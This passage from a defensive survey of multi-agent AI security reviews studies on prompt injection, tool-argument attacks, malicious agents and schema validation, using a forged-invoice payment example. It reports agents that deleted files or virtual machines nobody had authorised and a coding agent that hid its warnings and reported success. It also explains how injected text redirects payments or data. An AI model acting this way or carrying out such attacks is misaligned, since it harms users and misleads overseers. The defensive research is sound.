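Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, studied a different failure, in which the user is malicious and the agents ought to refuse. They adapted tests of browser use, desktop use and programming to 13 arrangements of agents. For each harmful task, they recorded whether the system refused while planning, refused after the planner had delegated the work, took some harmful action without finishing, or completed the task. For GPT-4o on 100 harmful browser tasks, the percentages were:

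| Arrangement | Refused in planning | Refused in execution | Partly carried out | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75 | 1 | 14 | 10 |
| Orchestrator checking after every step | 82 | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Orchestrator with two specialists | 40 | 2 | 20 | 38 |
| Orchestrator with three specialists | 43 | 5 | 25 | 27 |
| Orchestrator with four specialists | 45 | 2 | 22 | 31 |
| Four peers without an orchestrator | 78 | 4 | 11 | 7 |

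In the largest specialist team, one agent opened pages, another filled in forms, and the others scrolled and clicked. Hagag and colleagues suggest that each specialist sees too little of the task to recognise the harm, and that the orchestrator, the agent that plans and delegates, divides up the work without judging whether it is safe.

Most of the protection was lost while the orchestrator was planning, before any handoff. With two specialists, refusals at that stage fell from 75% to 40%, even though the orchestrator had the whole request. The specialists then refused 2 of the 60 tasks that reached them, about the same rate as the single agent, which refused 1 of the 25 tasks it had started. It is unclear why the same model refuses less often when it has specialists to direct.

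Checking after every step comes closest to restoring what a single agent can do. The executor takes one action, then returns control to the orchestrator, which knows the original request. This arrangement completed 3% of harmful tasks, compared with 27–38% for the specialists, but it differed from the single agent by only seven tasks, which may be chance. On programming tasks it did worse than a single agent, completing 25% of harmful tasks compared with 9.4%. A chain that designed, coded, reviewed and tested in turn completed 42.5%.

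More context did not reliably help either. When every agent could read the full history of the task, the four browser specialists completed 33% of harmful tasks instead of 31%, and the programming specialists completed 24% instead of 17.5%. Only the programming peers completed fewer, 15% instead of 21%. An agent may have the information it needs for a check and still not make it.

These figures come from an old model. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the programming tasks, but Qwen3-VL's completion rate rose from 9% alone to 40% with two specialists.

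Neither study measures injected arguments. Xu and colleagues tested without an attacker and mostly counted calls to tools that the user had reserved. In the tests by Hagag and colleagues, the request itself was harmful, so an agent could refuse without looking at any outside material. In the invoice attack, the user is honest, the tool is the right one, and only a number is wrong. A pair of agents could pass both tests perfectly and still pay the forged invoice, because neither experiment included a comparison with the source text, which is the check the paying agent cannot make.

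### The Codex deletions of July 2026

A real case from July 2026 involved a wrong argument and, by some accounts, a handoff. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files they had not asked it to touch. One of them, the investor Matt Shumer, lost most of the files in his home directory. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent with a reviewing role reportedly got the home directory's path wrong during a cleanup and ran a delete command on it.

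Another developer, Joey Kudish, described a case even closer to a bad argument being passed from one agent to another. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports his account that Sol finished the requested task and then began a cleanup of its own, in which a sub-agent received an incorrect or incomplete path and started deleting files from the home directory. The path is an authority-bearing argument, but nobody had planted it.

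Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex at OpenAI, said the deletions most commonly happened when users had enabled full access and were running Codex without its automatic reviewer or its sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model tried to point HOME, the variable that stores the location of the home directory, to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. His explanation does not mention a handoff, and a single agent could make the same error, so the evidence that a handoff contributed comes from the users' accounts.

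Xu and colleagues use the case to introduce their work on lost authorisation, and write that OpenAI traced the deletion to file access that the user's request never authorised. That goes further than Sottiaux's statement, which describes a mistaken deletion in a mode the user switched on. Ticong reports that Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode. Shumer had given the agent the power to delete the files but had not asked it to, much as the company in the invoice example lets the paying agent use its account without approving every payee.

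Another incident casts doubt on whether agents check their own arguments. Ticong recounts, from OpenAI's documentation for Sol, that a user approved removing three named virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others and deleted workspaces on them without asking. The account mentions no second agent. Comparing the chosen machines with the names the user gave would have been enough to stop the deletion.

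### When a second agent catches the error

A second agent can also add a check, as Codex's automatic reviewer does. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex sends the reviewer the planned action and the recent context. The reviewer can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one if the user has given sufficient authorisation. It therefore sees the finished call and at least some of what the user said, which is more than the paying agent sees.

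Sottiaux said the reviewer checks for high-risk actions like these deletions and rejects them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). His statement gives no figures for how often it succeeds. OpenAI warns in its Codex documentation that the reviewer evaluates only requests to cross a boundary, and that it can make mistakes, especially when somebody is trying to deceive it.

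In the programming tests by Hagag and colleagues with two specialists, the orchestrator refused only 14% of the harmful tasks. The specialists refused another 36%, or about four in ten of the tasks that reached them, whereas the browser specialists refused almost none. One likely reason is that a specialist can see the purpose of a request to write malicious code even when it arrives alone, but not the purpose of an instruction to click a button. An account number on its own is similarly hard to judge.

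The second agent's access to information also matters in ordinary code review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI system in which one model reviews code that another has written. According to ZenML's *Deploying agentic code review at scale with GPT-5 Codex*, the reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole code base and run the program. The paying agent can test an account number in a similar way only if it can consult the invoice or a register of suppliers.

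A reviewer also needs the power to stop the call. In one version of the two-level hierarchy, Xu and colleagues gave the four workers specialised roles, including checking the work against the user's constraints. Unauthorised actions occurred in 12.6% of tasks, slightly more than the 11.7% without specialised roles. The compliance worker depended on its supervisor for information, and it could report a problem but not block another worker's call. The gate that kept its rules outside the team worked from the user's request and finished its check before the call ran.

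OpenAI also seems to have updated Codex to verify the target of a deletion before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a short briefing based on another outlet's report. This puts the check at the last step, after any handoff or change to the path.

For the invoice system, the simplest way to restore both comparisons would be to send the paying agent the user's request and the supplier's e-mail. But the agent that can pay would then read the attacker's text, which the split was meant to prevent. A separate checking agent could instead read the request, the e-mail and the proposed payment, with the power to hold a payment but not to make or change one. A deceptive e-mail might still lead it to approve a forged account or hold an honest supplier's payment, but could not make it start a payment.

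## How often do attacks across agents succeed?

Published success rates for attacks on multi-agent systems range from zero to 100%, partly because researchers count different things as success. An attack on the invoice system has to get through three stages. First, the forged e-mail misleads the reading agent, which passes on the attacker's account number. The paying agent then proposes a call to `pay_invoice` with that number, and finally the host program executes the call. The chance that the attacker receives the money is

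P(payment) = P(misled) × P(proposed | misled) × P(executed | proposed)

where each of the last two factors counts only attacks that got through the stage before. With invented rates of 40%, 90% and 50%, the attacker would receive money in 18% of attempts, but a test that stopped after the first stage would report 40%.

### Misleading an agent

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured the first stage in a system for analysing financial documents. An orchestrator directs five specialist agents, which retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance and produce the output. The researchers tried 14 attack routes with 50 texts each, and counted a success when the targeted agent acted outside its permitted scope. Four of the six agents did so at least once, although their prompts included instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

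The researchers then added four defences:

- Each agent signs its messages cryptographically and attaches a record of who contributed to them. Recipients set unsigned messages aside.
- A filter checks every message that enters or leaves an agent for the wrong format, excessive length and text that looks like an instruction.
- The infrastructure limits each agent to the tools its role requires.
- A monitor flags unusual patterns of communication.

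| Success rate by type of attack | User input (3 routes) | Tool outputs (4) | Messages between agents (4) | Manipulating the orchestrator (3) | All 14 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Filtering | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
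| Monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four defences | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The last column averages the routes with equal weight. Used alone, filtering lowers the overall rate by about 13 percentage points, signing by 10, monitoring by 9.5 and role limits by 5. These reductions add up to more than the 28 points gained from using all four together, so the defences partly stop the same attacks.

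Paul and Nandy report an overall rate of 4.2% for all four defences, but their figures for the four groups average 3.2%. Some of the group figures are also hard to reconcile with the number of attempts. Four routes with 50 texts each make 200 attempts, and 1.2% of 200 is 2.4 successes.

The result for signing is the least plausible. The researchers say it blocks three of the four message routes. Attacks on the fourth, in which an agent's long replies push the recipient's instructions out of its context, worked 28% of the time. If signing has no effect on that route, the average success rate across the four routes must be at least 7%, but the reported figure is 2.8%. Signing also should not be able to stop attacks that mislead a genuine agent. In the invoice system, the reading agent would sign the forged account number with its own valid key.

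The starting rates probably overstate the risk for any one model. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest rate for each route. When attack texts failed in early rounds, they also rewrote them to get past the agents' instructions. They then tested the defences against a fixed set of texts, so an attacker who adapted to the defences might succeed more than 4.2% of the time.

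Paul and Nandy do not report how many legitimate tasks the system completed with the defences on. The defences add only about 225 milliseconds to a workflow with 15 messages. The filter wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless material, which could matter more than the delay. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages, about 30% of ordinary workflows would have at least one message flagged.

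For tool-argument injection, the main limitation of this test is its definition of success. Paying an invoice is within the paying agent's scope, whichever account number it uses, so role limits would allow a payment to a forged account. The test might not count that payment as a successful attack.

Other tests of this stage give much higher or much lower rates. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports that prompt injection succeeded in 61–72% of runs, depending on the model. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), two prompts each failed in all five attempts to extract sensitive information from a root agent with sub-agents. When the researchers repeated one of the prompts up to 15 times, it worked in three of five trials. Five attempts are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, because an attack that works 45% of the time would fail five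 times in a row in about one in 20 tests.

### Does a false value reach the final result?

Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, started with an agent that was already malicious. Their system has no orchestrator. Each agent does the part of the task it can handle, then passes the rest to another agent of its choice, which the researchers call hop-by-hop delegation. The tasks come from HiddenBench, a set of puzzles whose clues are spread among the agents so that none can solve a puzzle alone. Teams of four agents attempted 20 puzzles five times each, with one agent chosen at random to be malicious.

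An attack succeeded if the team gave a wrong answer to a puzzle that it had solved without the attacker. The rates cover only runs in which the task reached the malicious agent:

| What the malicious agent does | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the user a wrong answer | 100% | 100% |
| Rewrites the user's task | 100% | 100% |
| Tells another agent to give a wrong answer | 86% | 91% |
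| Passes on an altered intermediate result | 46% | 86% |
| Changes the record of completed work | 43% | 56% |

With GPT-6.1 Sol, only about 71% of the runs with an altered intermediate result reached the malicious agent. Including the runs that did not, this attack succeeded in about 33% of the runs that the team had solved without an attacker.

An altered intermediate result does less damage than a wrong final answer because other agents still have their own clues to work through, and the false result may not affect their conclusion. Laws and colleagues suggest that Qwen is easier to derail because it already struggles with the puzzles. It solved only 38 of 100 without an attacker, so some of its failures under attack might have happened anyway. Its 86% also comes from only about 21 runs.

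The paying agent in the invoice example has no clues of its own, so a false account number from the reading agent becomes the final result. The 46% rate for the stronger model may therefore underestimate how often attacks would succeed against such a payment system. A supplier register would give the paying agent its own information, much as the agents in the puzzles have their own clues.

The researchers' defence is a signed record of the whole task. Each message includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so later agents can detect changes to the user's request or to the record of completed work. The agents detected all such changes while the task was running, but could only narrow the blame to two agents. For attacks that follow the protocol, such as passing on a false result under a valid signature, a language model reads the record afterwards and names the agent it considers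 responsible.

On average, the defence identified the malicious agent, or a pair that included it, in 98% of attacks. The rate was lowest for altered intermediate results, at 83%, among the 13 attacks tested. The auditing model's prompt states that exactly one agent is malicious and requires the model to choose one even if none stands out. The results therefore do not show how often it would accuse an honest agent after a run with no attack. The audit would also come too late to stop a payment, although it could help the company find out which agent supplied the wrong number.

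### Getting the call executed

In an early experiment, *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested whether attacks could reach a dangerous tool in three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with models from 2024. The user asked for the contents of a file or web page that held a false error message. One agent reported the error, and the orchestrator then had another agent run the attacker's program. The researchers replaced the program's execution with a harmless marker and counted an attack as successful when the system reached it.

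Attacks using malicious web pages succeeded 45–64% of the time on average, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. Three older injection texts succeeded in 0–1% of runs. The researchers ran each combination of framework, model and wording ten times. The reported averages do not always match the results for individual models. In one AutoGen arrangement, the four models had success rates of 73%, 100%, 73% and 60%. The average of these is 76.5%, but the reported average is 58%.

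Triedman and colleagues also saw attacks succeed after an agent had spotted the danger. In several runs with Crew AI, the coding agent wrote warnings next to the malicious code but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered the coding agent to run the code. The attacker didn't have to mislead every agent, because the warnings never reached the orchestrator, which made the decision.

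Later work suggests that ordinary prompt injection can succeed against teams of agents. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in a staff database. An orchestrator answered users' questions with the help of a database agent and an agent that could send e-mail. The attacker had no access to the private table of social security numbers, so the attack could work only when a user with access asked a harmless question. The database agent then read the planted text, retrieved the numbers and passed the orchestrator a request to have them sent to the attacker.

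This is one of the stricter tests, because an attack counted only if the right data reached the attacker's e-mail address. That address is an authority-bearing argument, and it crossed two handoffs between the database and the e-mail tool. In 3,000 runs per model, the attack succeeded about once in every 4–9 questions with GPT-4.1 mini, once in 9–20 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and once in 17–56 with GPT-4.1, depending on the database and how much the attacker knew about it. It succeeded once in total with o4-mini and never with Claude Sonnet 4.

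Even a low rate can matter if the planted text stays in place. The chance of at least one leak in n questions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

if each question leaks data independently with probability p. At one leak per 500 questions, the chance reaches 63% after 500 questions. A company of 100 people would ask that many in five days if each person asked one a day.

Claude Sonnet 4 was less resistant to attacks when it worked with a weaker model. As the orchestrator of GPT-4.1 mini agents, it let through about one attack in 6–16, because the database agent had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose. When GPT-4.1 mini was the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 ran the other agents, at most one attack in 84 succeeded. This suggests that the invoice company should use its stronger model to read e-mails. In tests of users' limits, Xu and colleagues also found that having a strong model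 lead weaker ones resulted in more unauthorised actions.

Adding agents does not always make attacks easier. Naik and colleagues compared a database agent working alone with one working under an orchestrator, with the attacker's goal changed to copying private data into the public table. Adding the orchestrator raised the attack success rate for GPT-4.1 from about one in 167–250 questions to one in 42–63, but slightly lowered it for Gemini, from one in 23–39 to one in 24–62. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) also found that using several agents increased the risk and reversed some of the safety differences seen with single agents.

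Newer commercial agents remain vulnerable to attackers who can keep trying. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) tested staged attacks on Claude Code and Codex, in which planted text could pass through files, memory or sub-agents before a harmful action. Within a fixed limit on retries, 505 of 837 planned attacks on Claude Code (60%) and 765 of 1,016 on Codex (75%) worked at least once. A single attempt would succeed less often.

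Released products have had flaws at the execution stage too. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a review of prompt injection incidents, includes a flaw in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) that allowed remote code execution. Auto-GPT's unsafe handling of file names, described earlier, also allowed it. Neither flaw depended on a handoff between agents. Both confirm that injected text can reach a dangerous operation in real software, but vulnerability records don't measure how often attempts succeed.

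### Attacks that change only an argument

None of these multi-agent experiments tests whether an attacker can change the arguments of a call that was already expected. In the test by Naik and colleagues, the attacker chose the recipient of an e-mail, but nobody had asked for an e-mail. Nobody had asked for the programs in the experiment by Triedman and colleagues either. A system that blocks unexpected calls could stop both attacks and still pay a forged invoice, because the payment call would be expected.

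Tests of single agents usually mix the two kinds of attack as well. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) divides AgentDojo's attacks into 524 that use a different tool from the user's task and 85 that keep the tool but change an argument. With no defence, attacks on Qwen3-max succeeded 21.2% of the time overall, or in about 129 of the 609 cases. From that total alone, the success rate for the 85 argument attacks could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

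Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, measured argument attacks separately and knew of no earlier study that had done so. In each test, the user's task already required the tool, and text on a web page was written to change one of its arguments. Without a defence, models used the attacker's value in 81–100% of cases. These figures cover calls proposed by a single agent, with no handoff to another agent and no later check that might stop the calls.

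Argument attacks were also harder to defend against than attacks on tool choice. Russinovich developed a defence that alters a model's internal activity while it reads tool results, then tested it on one model, using 24 wordings of each attack in 18 cases. Tool-choice attacks succeeded with at least one wording in 3 cases, and argument attacks did so in 13. The most effective wordings resembled routine corrections, which the defence had not learned to suppress.

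In a further test, an automated attacker rewrote its texts in response to the defended model's behaviour. It succeeded in 17.5% of cases across all AgentDojo environments, but in 46% of banking cases. The successful text in banking was a false line in a bill, which contained no instruction for the defence to detect.

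## What do schema checks stop, and what passes them?

A false detail in an invoice can only do harm once it becomes a value in a tool call. Ordinary code can check that value before the call runs, a step called validation. Validation doesn't need a language model, and planted text cannot override its rules.

### The order of the checks

| Step | What the code does | Examples of what it rejects |
|---|---|---|
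| 1. Parse | Turns the text of the call into named values | Broken JSON; a field that appears twice |
| 2. Types and required fields | Compares each value with the schema | An amount of "four hundred"; a call with no payee |
| 3. Ranges and lengths | Applies limits | A negative amount; a memo of 5,000 characters |
| 4. Permitted values | Looks for the value in a fixed list | A database region that the company does not use |
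| 5. Standard form | Rewrites equivalent spellings in one way | Usually nothing, but step 6 depends on it |
| 6. Meaning | Works out what the value would do | A path that leads out of its folder; a query that changes data |

A JSON schema can express steps 2 to 4. The last two steps need code written for the particular tool, and they must run in that order because a path can begin with the name of a permitted folder and still lead outside it. A program that compares the path's text before resolving it would accept a file outside the folder. If the permitted values in step 4 have several spellings, the program must also convert the value to its standard form before checking it.

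Queries are harder to check. Searching for words such as "delete" misses some harmful queries and blocks harmless ones that contain the word. Running the query under a read-only database account is safer.

JSON Schema also accepts arguments that a tool's schema doesn't declare, unless the schema sets `additionalProperties` to false. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected the schemas of 5,778 tools on 106 MCP servers and found that every one accepted undeclared fields at the top level. The weather example in the MCP specification does too.

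### Three payments

A closed schema for `pay_invoice`, for a company that pays British suppliers and limits each payment to £10,000, could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "payee_account": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^GB[0-9]{2}[A-Z]{4}[0-9]{14}$"
    },
    "amount": {
      "type": "number",
      "exclusiveMinimum": 0,
      "maximum": 10000
    },
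    "memo": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 140 }
  },
  "required": ["payee_account", "amount", "memo"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The pattern describes a British international account number, which has the country code, two check digits, four letters for the bank and fourteen more digits. Suppose the paying agent proposes three payments, each with one doubtful value:

| Doubtful value | Result |
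|---|---|
| `payee_account`: GB82WEST1234569876543 | Rejected, one digit short |
| `amount`: 40000 | Rejected, above the limit |
| `payee_account`: GB82WEST12345698765432, which belongs to the attacker | Accepted |

Stricter format rules would not catch the third value, because a bank issued the attacker's number and it is as well formed as the supplier's. The check digits are calculated from the rest of the number, so a program can use them to detect most typing errors, but they are also correct in the attacker's number.

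When a call fails validation, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends returning the error to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. This works well for a date in the wrong format. It is risky for the short account number, because the paying agent doesn't have the e-mail and may invent the missing digit. The check digits would probably expose the invention, but they would not supply the right number. An error about the limit could lead the agent to split £40,000 into four payments of £10,000, each of which would pass because the schema applies to one call at a time. A payment system could instead send account-number and limit errors to a person, and add up payments to each supplier over a day or a week.

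### Replacing the account number with a supplier register

The company can go further and remove the account number from the call. With the supplier register described earlier, the first argument can be an identifier:

```json
"supplier_id": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["SUP-0112", "SUP-0138", "SUP-0207"]
}
```

The payment service looks up the account after it receives the call. The schema rejects anything except the three identifiers, so an agent cannot pass the attacker's account number to the service, even if the forged e-mail deceives both agents.

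The attacker can still try to influence which supplier the agents choose, as in the earlier false-merger example. The amount and memo also still come from the e-mail. If the attacker forges an invoice in a real supplier's name, the agents would send money to that supplier's real account, which costs the company money but usually doesn't benefit the attacker.

The register is the obvious next target. A forged e-mail about new bank details used to be an attack on one payment, but now it is a request to edit a record that all later payments will use. If the agent that reads the e-mail can make that edit, the attack still works through the register. Somebody outside the agents' control has to approve changes, for example by calling the supplier on a number already on file. The company also needs to protect the program that looks up the account and keep a history of who changed what.

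An identifier should not give permission by itself. The MCP specification gives similar advice about handles, the identifiers that tools return for things like a shopping basket. It calls a handle "a name, not a capability" and advises servers with authenticated users to check the caller's authorization on every call. For the payment service, this would mean checking both that SUP-0138 exists and that the paying agent is allowed to pay it.

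### Restricting what the agents can pass to each other

Developers can apply the same kind of restriction to the handoff between agents. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) divided the work between a quarantined agent, which reads outside material, and a privileged agent, which acts. The quarantined agent can pass on whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. The privileged agent can also place text, such as a meeting description, in a result without reading it.

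Their bug-fixing agent uses something close to a supplier register. The quarantined agent reads the bug report and names each suspicious file by its position in a list that the system made beforehand. Ordinary code then replaces the position with the file's path. The researchers compared this design and two others with undefended agents:

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, restricted handoff | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, restricted handoff |
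|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90% | 91% | 63% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros are unsurprising, because a number between 0 and 10 cannot contain an instruction. Restricting the handoff did not measurably reduce performance in the two simpler tasks, but the bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer tasks. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to how much these tasks depend on the wording of the bug report. They also had to experiment on separate development tasks before settling on a handoff format.

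The design has an important gap for invoices. An account number can be a whole number, so the reading agent could pass the attacker's account through a permitted type. The restriction stops planted instructions from reaching the paying agent, but not planted values. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent deception, and they exclude false information from their threat model. Choosing from a list of suppliers would close this gap for the account but not for the amount.

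### Who should run the checks?

| Where the check runs | What it can use | How a bad value can get past |
|---|---|---|
| Reading agent's runtime | The e-mail and the extracted details | A later step changes the value |
| Paying agent's runtime | The finished call, and the user's request if the system forwards it | Another program calls the tool directly |
| Payment tool | The value it is about to use, the register and past payments | The tool doesn't know what the user wanted |

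Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a check close to the model has more information about the task, while one close to the resource is harder to bypass. Checks on format and permitted values need little information about the task, so the tool is the best place for them. A check there runs at the last point before execution and covers every agent and program that makes payments. Earlier checks are still useful because the reading agent can return to the e-mail when a digit is missing.

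The MCP specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, and FINOS's *Tool Chain Validation and Sanitization*, a control for multi-agent systems in finance, requires validation against a schema before execution. But *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, warns that MCP leaves strict validation to whoever builds the system. It describes open-source agents that passed unchecked parameters to simple tools, letting attackers run their own commands.

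The tool must also run the same call that the validator checked. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz showed that attackers can exploit differences in how two programs read one call, and that strict schema validation did not stop these attacks. They instead parse the call once, keep only the fields in the approved schema, and give the resulting object to the program that executes it. If the object crosses a network, the validator seals it cryptographically so nobody can change it on the way. In their tests, this method stopped all 7,412 hostile inputs and blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls.

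### Do real tools check what they receive?

Two string arguments can need quite different checks, for instance if one is a database query and the other a web address. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing system built around this observation. A schema may not record the difference, but the tool's description usually does, because a model needs that information to use the tool properly. A tool described as reading "a file within the workspace", for example, should refuse files elsewhere.

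ToFu tests one tool at a time:

1. A language model reads the tool's description and schema. It selects suitable checks from a library of 74 and writes about 11 starting inputs.
2. A fuzzer, a program that varies inputs automatically, alters these for 60 seconds. It keeps to the schema and favours inputs that reach new parts of the tool's code.
3. Ordinary code decides whether the tool has broken a rule. For tools written in Python, it records operations such as opening files, contacting network addresses and running commands. For JavaScript tools, it mainly looks at whether the tool accepted an input that it should have refused.

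The language model therefore helps to choose the tests but does not judge the results. Ananto and colleagues applied ToFu to 273 public MCP servers with 3,405 tools, although only about 1,500 tools ran in each full pass. It reported 508 possible flaws. After discarding 103 and merging duplicates, the researchers had 253 confirmed flaws, which affected 343 tools on 118 servers:

| Flaw | Number |
|---|---|
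| Returning dangerous input without making it safe to display | 115 |
| Following a path outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Writing input to a log in a way that allows forged entries | 58 |
| Contacting a network address that should be off limits | 7 |
| Sending data out | 5 |
| Running part of the input as a system command | 3 |
| Leaving a temporary file behind | 1 |

In one case, a tool for taking screenshots of web pages checked only that its argument was a valid address. When the address pointed to a file on the server's disk, the tool returned a picture of the file. The argument had the right type and the tool reported success, so neither a schema check nor a search for crashes would have found the flaw.

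About two-thirds of the flaws concern displayed text or logs, and their harm depends on what reads the output. The 64 path flaws matter more here because a path is an authority-bearing argument. The 43% flaw rate covers only servers the researchers could run. They left out those that needed an outside service or credentials they didn't have, which probably excludes most payment tools.

A further experiment supports the point about strings. Running all 74 checks on every tool more than doubled the number of reports. Among tools that ToFu had not flagged before, over 90% of the new reports were false, though running every check also revealed 13 real flaws that the model's choices had missed. With only the 11 checks that always run, the number of suspected path flaws fell from about 100 to zero.

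ToFu tests individual tools. Ananto and colleagues leave following values between agents to future work. ToFu would also probably not flag `pay_invoice` for paying the attacker. To do so, it would need a description stating that the account must belong to the supplier, and a check with access to the register.

### When an approved tool changes

A schema that was strict when a company approved it may not stay strict. The NSA warns that servers can often gain new capabilities after approval without asking the user again. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example from Desktop Commander, a tool server that can run commands. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an optional `shell` argument, which selects the program that interprets the command. The update was compatible by the usual definition, because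 every old call still worked. But a company that had written its safety rules for one interpreter could no longer rely on them.

If an update to `pay_invoice` added an optional `receipt_email` argument, the paying agent's old calls would still work, but an attacker could now use planted text to make the agent send payment details to a stranger.

The simplest way to detect such changes is pinning. The client stores a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved schema and suspends the tool if the fingerprint changes. This also interrupts work when an update is harmless or makes the tool stricter. Ameur and colleagues propose asking for approval only when an update could give the agent more authority. An update from schema S to schema S′ is safe under their rule if

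π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

where K is the set of authority-bearing arguments, together with any undeclared fields, and π_K[S] is the set of value combinations that these can have in calls that S accepts. In other words, the new schema must not allow any combination that the old one ruled out. Leaving an argument out counts as a value, because the server then decides for itself. By default, the rule treats every argument as authority-bearing, so a server cannot avoid the check by giving a dangerous argument a harmless name.

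The researchers compared successive releases of 39 public MCP servers, 604 releases in all, and found 1,197 changes to the schemas of existing tools. Of these, 580 were compatible, and 412 of the compatible changes widened what some argument could do:

| When the client asks for approval again | Requests | Compatible widenings accepted without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the tool's definition, including its description | 2,004 | 0 |
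| Any change to the schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| Only if old calls might fail | 617 | 412 |
| If any argument might gain new values (SchemaCaps) | 645 | 0 |

Most of the 412 widenings were probably harmless. The researchers judged that at least 76 added or widened an authority-bearing argument, and two servers accounted for most of the cases. The study therefore confirms that the problem exists but does not show how common it is across all MCP servers.

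Ameur and colleagues also staged four attacks that depended on a widened schema, using a script in place of a language model. Pinning and SchemaCaps each stopped all four, while the compatibility rule stopped none. A separate test on artificial schemas exposed a mistake in an earlier version of SchemaCaps, which accepted 27 of 330 widening changes. The corrected version accepted none.

SchemaCaps requests approval about half as often as pinning the schema, but it would accept an update that only edits the description or makes the schema stricter. A malicious server could change its behaviour in such an update, and pinning the whole definition would at least draw attention to it. A company with a single payment tool would get few requests anyway, so it may as well pin everything. The reduction in requests matters more for an agent with hundreds of tools, whose user could start approving updates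 without reading them.

Pinning also affects how the company should store its supplier register. If the schema lists every supplier, adding one changes the schema and suspends the tool under either rule. It is simpler to give the schema a fixed format for supplier identifiers, have the payment service look them up, and approve new suppliers separately.

Few clients seem to ask for approval again when a tool's schema widens. Ameur and colleagues examined eight products and found none that did, although they could not determine how two of them behaved. VS Code, for example, ties approvals to an identifier based on the tool's name, so an approval remains valid after the schema changes. An optional feature in Vercel's AI SDK reports that a tool has changed, but not whether it has gained authority.

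Comparing schemas cannot detect a server that changes its behavior but keeps the same schema. When the researchers tested this case, the attack succeeded under every rule. For example, if the payment service starts sending money for SUP-0138 to a different account, neither the call nor the schema will change.

### Valid values with the wrong origin or purpose

A schema check can't tell whether the values in a call came from the user or an attacker. Suppose the paying agent makes two identical calls, each paying £400 to SUP-0138 for "invoice 2217". The user asked for the first, and planted text in an e-mail caused the second. A validator that checks only the call against its schema must return the same result for both, however detailed the schema is. A limit on repeated payments might block the second call, but if the attacker's call came first, it would block the user's payment instead.

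Content arguments also have this problem. The debugging report in the earlier example contained secret settings, but any schema that accepts text would have let it through.

To tell such calls apart, a system needs information from outside the call, either a record of where each value came from or the user's original request. The schema can still help decide which values need this check. *CapLite* (2026), for instance, uses tool names, descriptions and schemas to derive a policy that compares authority-bearing values with the request.

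## How can a system track where each argument came from?

Information-flow control records where each value in a call came from. The system labels each value when it arrives, combines the labels whenever it combines values, and checks them before a sensitive action. Ordinary code does the checking, and it doesn't have to decide whether text looks malicious.

### How labels combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced a value, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. In the simplest version of integrity, a value is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and one untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted:

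T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔ stands for combining two labels. If an agent takes an amount from a supplier's e-mail and subtracts a credit that the user typed, the result is untrusted. Confidentiality works similarly. If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a memo based on both.

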